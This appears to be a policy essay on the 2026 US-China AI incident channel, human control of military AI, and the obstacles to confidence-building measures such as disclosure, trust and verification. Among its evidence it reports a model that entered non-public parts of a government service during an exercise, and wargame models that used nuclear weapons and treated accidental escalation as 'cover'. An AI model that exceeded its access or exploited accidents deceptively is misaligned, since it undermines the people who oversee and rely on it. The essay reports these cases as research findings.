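The two governments announced the results in separate statements on 25 and 26 September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government called it an AI Dialogue.

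China's Foreign Ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treats the memorandum as separate from the AI channel and notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Because the channel is separate from the planned military line, it may not work like the hotline in an autonomous incidents agreement. Neither government specified in its announcement whether the channel covers military systems. Bessent has described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own models, which suggests he has in mind an advanced model that gets out of control or breaks into foreign computers. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, the military line would seem the more natural choice, but its terms are not public.

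### What the two governments have left undefined

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent gave somewhat more detail in New York on 10 November, saying that the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models and have a direct way to alert each other (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing or human judgment, so these may have been American hopes for the agenda rather than agreed items.

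A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

One case shows why the threshold for sending an alert is hard to set. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individuals' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether such a limited intrusion warranted an alert, and whether to send it immediately or after an investigation. If they waited, China might discover the intrusion first and take it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche warned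 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that the two governments could begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, without first settling the criteria, and share more over time. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his remarks from an October event, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November meeting would at least turn the talks into a regular series. Chan's suggestion is sensible for a first year, but it leaves officials to improvise in the first serious incident.

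It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that this might be the exchange the White House meant. If so, the presidents' conversation replaced the working session at which officials could have defined what counts as an incident.

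### The reported understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement about military AI. It would be the two countries' broadest commitment on the subject, since their 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. But reports of the agreement rely on Bessent's account, and no written statement released after the talks mentions it. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

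Bessent described the agreement in more than one way in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

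These are different rules. Suppose an admiral sends out fifty armed drones and lets them choose their own targets. The operation complies with the last version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first version every time a drone chooses a target without human involvement. The first version would change how both militaries plan to use autonomous systems, while the last may require nothing new, since few commanders would let software start a major operation. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to assume the weaker reading.

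### Proposals from unofficial talks

More precise wording has come from Track II dialogues, talks between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. In the week before the September summit, Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described an informal network of these dialogues at think tanks and universities. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

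Members of the two delegations published their ideas together. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, starts with what to regulate first. She points out that the obvious method, multiplying the probability of each kind of crisis by the harm it would do, requires probabilities that nobody has an accepted way to estimate. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese members, favours beginning with these systems while monitoring newer technology that might arrive suddenly.

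Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, adds several specific measures. The two countries would agree on a classification of failures and incidents, which the September channel lacks. They would notify each other of peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and other AI systems, and share the safety lessons afterwards. They would exchange their principles for testing military AI, but not the code. They would also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, and agree on ways to confirm that a message on an official line is genuine, since AI can now imitate a voice.

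Kahl's proposal for routine encounters, such as one ship shadowing another, is stricter than the shoot-second rule that Horowitz and Scharre suggested. Their rule would let an autonomous boat return fire by itself. Kahl would require a person to approve any use of weapons in peacetime, so a boat that mistook a flare for gunfire could not fire without approval. A boat that had lost its radio link could not fire at all, which is a reasonable limitation in peacetime if nobody is aboard.

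A commitment to human control is hard to verify. A patrol ship's crew can measure how far away a boat stays, but cannot see whether a person approved a shot it fired. Sun sees a related problem within each military. He writes that in many systems officially under human control, the person gives formal approval but has little real chance to intervene. He wants states to be able to demonstrate that the control is genuine, but does not explain how a state could show this to a rival without exposing the system.

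## The argument for these measures and the objections to each premise

The case for confidence-building measures rests on four claims: that military AI makes unintended escalation more likely, that rival governments share an interest in avoiding it, that they can tell each other enough to help without giving up a military advantage, and that they will use and trust the measures in a crisis. The first claim matters least, because a hotline would be worth its small cost even if AI left the risk of war unchanged. The measures would achieve very little if rivals did not care about avoiding unintended escalation or would not answer the hotline.

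### Whether military AI raises the risk

One worry is that people will trust machines too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

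Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI switched answers after its advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They attribute the peak to a beginner's overconfidence. But these figures combine switches to correct answers with switches to incorrect ones, so they show who relies on AI but not who relies on it too much.

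A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, members of the public followed it an estimated 18 percent of the time, and cadets about 8 percent. Military training may explain the difference, though the study cannot prove that it does, and identifying aircraft for course credit differs greatly from making decisions in a real crisis.

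Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That error can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* disaster, in which the crew overrode Aegis after it had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The officer who kept quiet out of trust in Aegis was on a different ship.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied what AI systems would recommend by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 percent of its games. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. One model,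 GPT-5.2, rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline.

Those rates depend a good deal on the design of the game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a single action in each of 76 crisis scenarios. The models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and even the model that chose strikes most often did so less than 2 percent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who asked once would not know that another run might have produced different advice. Neither study tested whether officers would act on a model's recommendations.

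In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives several reasons to expect caution. Militaries want their systems to work, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis. AI might even reduce some of the danger, because software that detected a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to check whether the warning was real. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) complains of "a great deal of hype" about how AI will transform deterrence.

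Horowitz reconciles the alarming and the reassuring views by proposing that trust in a technology passes through three stages. In the first, people overestimate the technology and stop checking its output, and this is when he thinks AI most threatens stability. In the second, disappointment leads them to trust it less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders were available. This stage is dangerous too, since an officer who ignores good software may miss evidence that an alarm is false. In the third stage, calibration, experience brings trust into line with performance.

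Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype, and that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Calibration also requires experience. Militaries will quickly gain experience with software that schedules repairs, but will gain hardly any with software that looks for a nuclear attack. Frequent updates make calibration harder still, because officers may learn where one version fails just as another replaces it. AI clearly adds new ways for escalation to begin, but it is still unknown whether AI makes escalation more likely overall.

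### Whether rivals share an interest in preventing it

In 2026 CNAS called military AI the most tractable subject for talks between the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Qi Haotian of Peking University agrees that both have reason to fear losing control, but doubts that recognising a common danger is enough (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In an ordinary security dilemma, each state arms only to feel safe, but frightens the other by doing so. Qi thinks AI makes this worse because each country also hopes the technology will shift the military balance in its favour, and that a country may win the race and still become less secure.

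Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University set a more demanding condition in a November 2025 reply to Sisson, writing that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward." Horowitz and Kahn make the more usual argument, recommending CBMs because rivals can adopt them without trusting each other. If trust had to come first, only governments that hardly needed the measures could adopt them. By September 2026 Xiao was arguing for practical cooperation despite mutual distrust, which is much closer to Horowitz and Kahn's view.

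Confidence-building measures for cyber operations are a discouraging precedent. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on several channels for cyber incidents, including one through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications. In October 2016 American officials used that channel to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. The warning got through, but the interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. States also value hacking because they can do it constantly and deny it, which gives them little reason to report it.

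Supporters of CBMs can answer that an autonomous boat that fires by mistake is a different kind of problem, because its owner did not want the shot either. That answer is weaker for the incident channel announced in 2026, because if an AI system breaks into a government's computers, that government may have good reason to suspect espionage.

The record on the India-China border is more mixed. A 1996 agreement prohibits both sides from opening fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. In June 2020, when the two governments still disagreed about where the line ran, their soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, but nobody fired a gun. Both armies had long practice in leaving their guns unused, and it is hard to say how much of that restraint came from the agreement and how much from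 fear of a larger war.

Galwan suggests that rivals can share an interest in limiting a fight even when they do not share an interest in avoiding it. But for armed drones, a rule like the one on the Indian border would have to shape their design as well as their orders. A soldier with a rifle can decide to use his fists, but a drone has no lesser option unless its designers provide one.

### How much states can afford to disclose

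"Why Arms Control Is So Rare", a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is the best-known statement of the problem with disclosure. An agreement to limit weapons requires enough openness for each side to see that the other is complying, but the same openness may show an enemy where and how to attack. A deal is therefore possible only if each side can safely reveal enough to reassure the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that in many rivalries this is impossible. They find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

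Suppose a government promises that its autonomous boats will never fire first. To be sure of this, a rival would want to know exactly what the boats' software counts as an attack. With that knowledge, the rival could also work out how close it can safely come and how to fool the sensors.

The trade-off is worse for the weaker side, which often depends on secrecy to keep its forces safe. Qi describes how better reconnaissance could let a stronger country find and strike a weaker one's nuclear forces, making the weaker country fear that it must "use it or lose it". Sun Chenghao, in the same collection by Xiao and colleagues, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. Sun proposes that the two governments build on principles they have already accepted "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". This is more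 cautious than Colin Kahl's programme, which included exchanging principles for testing military AI.

Timing is another obstacle. Justin Key Canfil's 2026 article "The Opacity Trap" deals with why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, cites it on governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. A navy that has not yet learned what its autonomous boats are good for will hesitate to promise how they will behave. If it waits until it knows, it may already have built a fleet and a doctrine around the behaviour a rival wants to restrict.

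Perry World House replies that people often overstate these difficulties. Military organisations absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that stay in flux "for years rather than months". Because much of the technology began in commercial companies, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and governments can refer to them without revealing a secret programme. This is a good answer for general standards, but it does not help with the details a rival most wants to know, such as when a particular weapon will fire, because no company publishes those.

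A better reply to Coe and Vaynman is that their theory concerns arms control, which requires far more disclosure than many CBMs do. A distance rule requires no access to software. A hotline reveals nothing until someone uses it. Advance notice reveals more, because a rival learns where to look, but a government patrolling waters it claims usually wants others to see its boats there. Measures that disclose little also teach a rival little. A neighbour notified of a patrol learns when the boats will arrive but not whether they are safe.

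Measures to improve testing are harder to defend in this way. Horowitz admits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that disclosure might make an adversary's AI "more reliable and therefore more effective". He would prefer to share something like permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because they make a weapon safer without making it more destructive. But he says it is technically unclear how to do this for AI.

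Even so, a rival's unreliable weapons are dangerous to the people near them. In peacetime, the American and Chinese navies might well each be better off if the other's boats recognised ships correctly. That changes if either navy expects a war soon. Qi therefore suggests only "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices, and only in the future.

### Whether governments would use and believe the measures

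China has several times declined to talk to the American military when tensions were high. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when the United States had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, and Politico reported that Chinese commanders were not returning the Pentagon's calls. China was cutting off contact to show its anger, so the line failed when it was most likely to be needed. China refused contact again after the balloon incident of February 2023.

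Some calls have gone through. Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure the Chinese that no attack was coming. Beijing may have been more willing to take these calls because neither followed a dispute for which it wanted to punish Washington.

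Chinese scholars do not seem hostile to hotlines in principle. Qi wants one for AI incidents, with the narrow purpose of establishing whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Questions of blame would wait. Officials would quickly exchange a few facts, including when the incident happened, any signs of spoofing, and what they were doing to contain it. They can report these things without apologising, which might make the call easier to answer. But Qi and the other contributors work at universities, and the officers who would have to answer may see things differently. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing also treats AI as a matter of regime and party security. Reporting an AI system out of control could therefore be embarrassing at home as well as abroad.

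A message that gets through may still be misunderstood. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team took steps it thought signalled restraint, but the Chinese team interpreted them as preparations for combat. This was one exercise, but the same kind of misreading helped bring China into the Korean War.

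Software accidents are especially hard to prove. When an aircraft crashes, foreign investigators can examine the wreckage. The owner of an autonomous boat can alter its records before handing them over, and a fault may not recur when engineers run the software again. Letting investigators inspect the code would raise the disclosure problem again. Payne's games included random accidents, in which the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the matches, and some models tried to exploit them. In one model's reasoning, its accidental escalation "may actually provide cover" for nuclear posturing it had planned. A government that suspects a rival of thinking this way will be slow to accept that a shot was a mistake.

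Notice given before an incident is more convincing than an explanation given afterwards, because a government can hardly invent a rule to excuse something that has not happened yet. The other side may need only enough reassurance to hold its fire while it investigates.

Another objection is that safety measures encourage risk-taking. If both navies expect a hotline to contain any accident, each may send its boats closer to the other's. China's old answer to American requests for safe distances, that ships are safest when they stay away, rests on similar reasoning. Payne's results offer some support for the objection. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. It lost all four such games against other models. But when it played against a copy of itself, the game ran to the full 40 turns,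 so predictable restraint was a disadvantage mainly against an opponent that would exploit it.

The objection applies more strongly to some measures than to others. A hotline limits the harm from an accident after it happens, so, like insurance, it may make people less careful. A rule that keeps boats 500 metres apart reduces recklessness directly. Annual reviews can also add consequences for risk-taking, as they did when American and Soviet officers had to answer for their crews' behaviour under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

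How far that Cold War experience applies today is uncertain. Horowitz and Scharre conceded in the CNAS (2021) report that international competition now has a different character, which makes CBMs harder to adopt. Lonergan thinks the history can shed "some light" on American and Chinese efforts, but that today's politics and the nature of AI bring new challenges and opportunities. She thinks the 2026 dialogue and incident channel, which have no means of enforcement or verification, could at most reduce tension and the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She does not expect them to slow either country's work on AI or alter the balance between them.

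Dong Ting of Tsinghua University similarly argues that the Washington-Moscow hotline settled no fundamental Cold War dispute but in some crises gave leaders a few more hours to decide. The two superpowers set it up only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the United States and China to start talking before a crisis, by holding routine conversations when nothing is wrong. Neither government has yet kept up such conversations through a serious quarrel.
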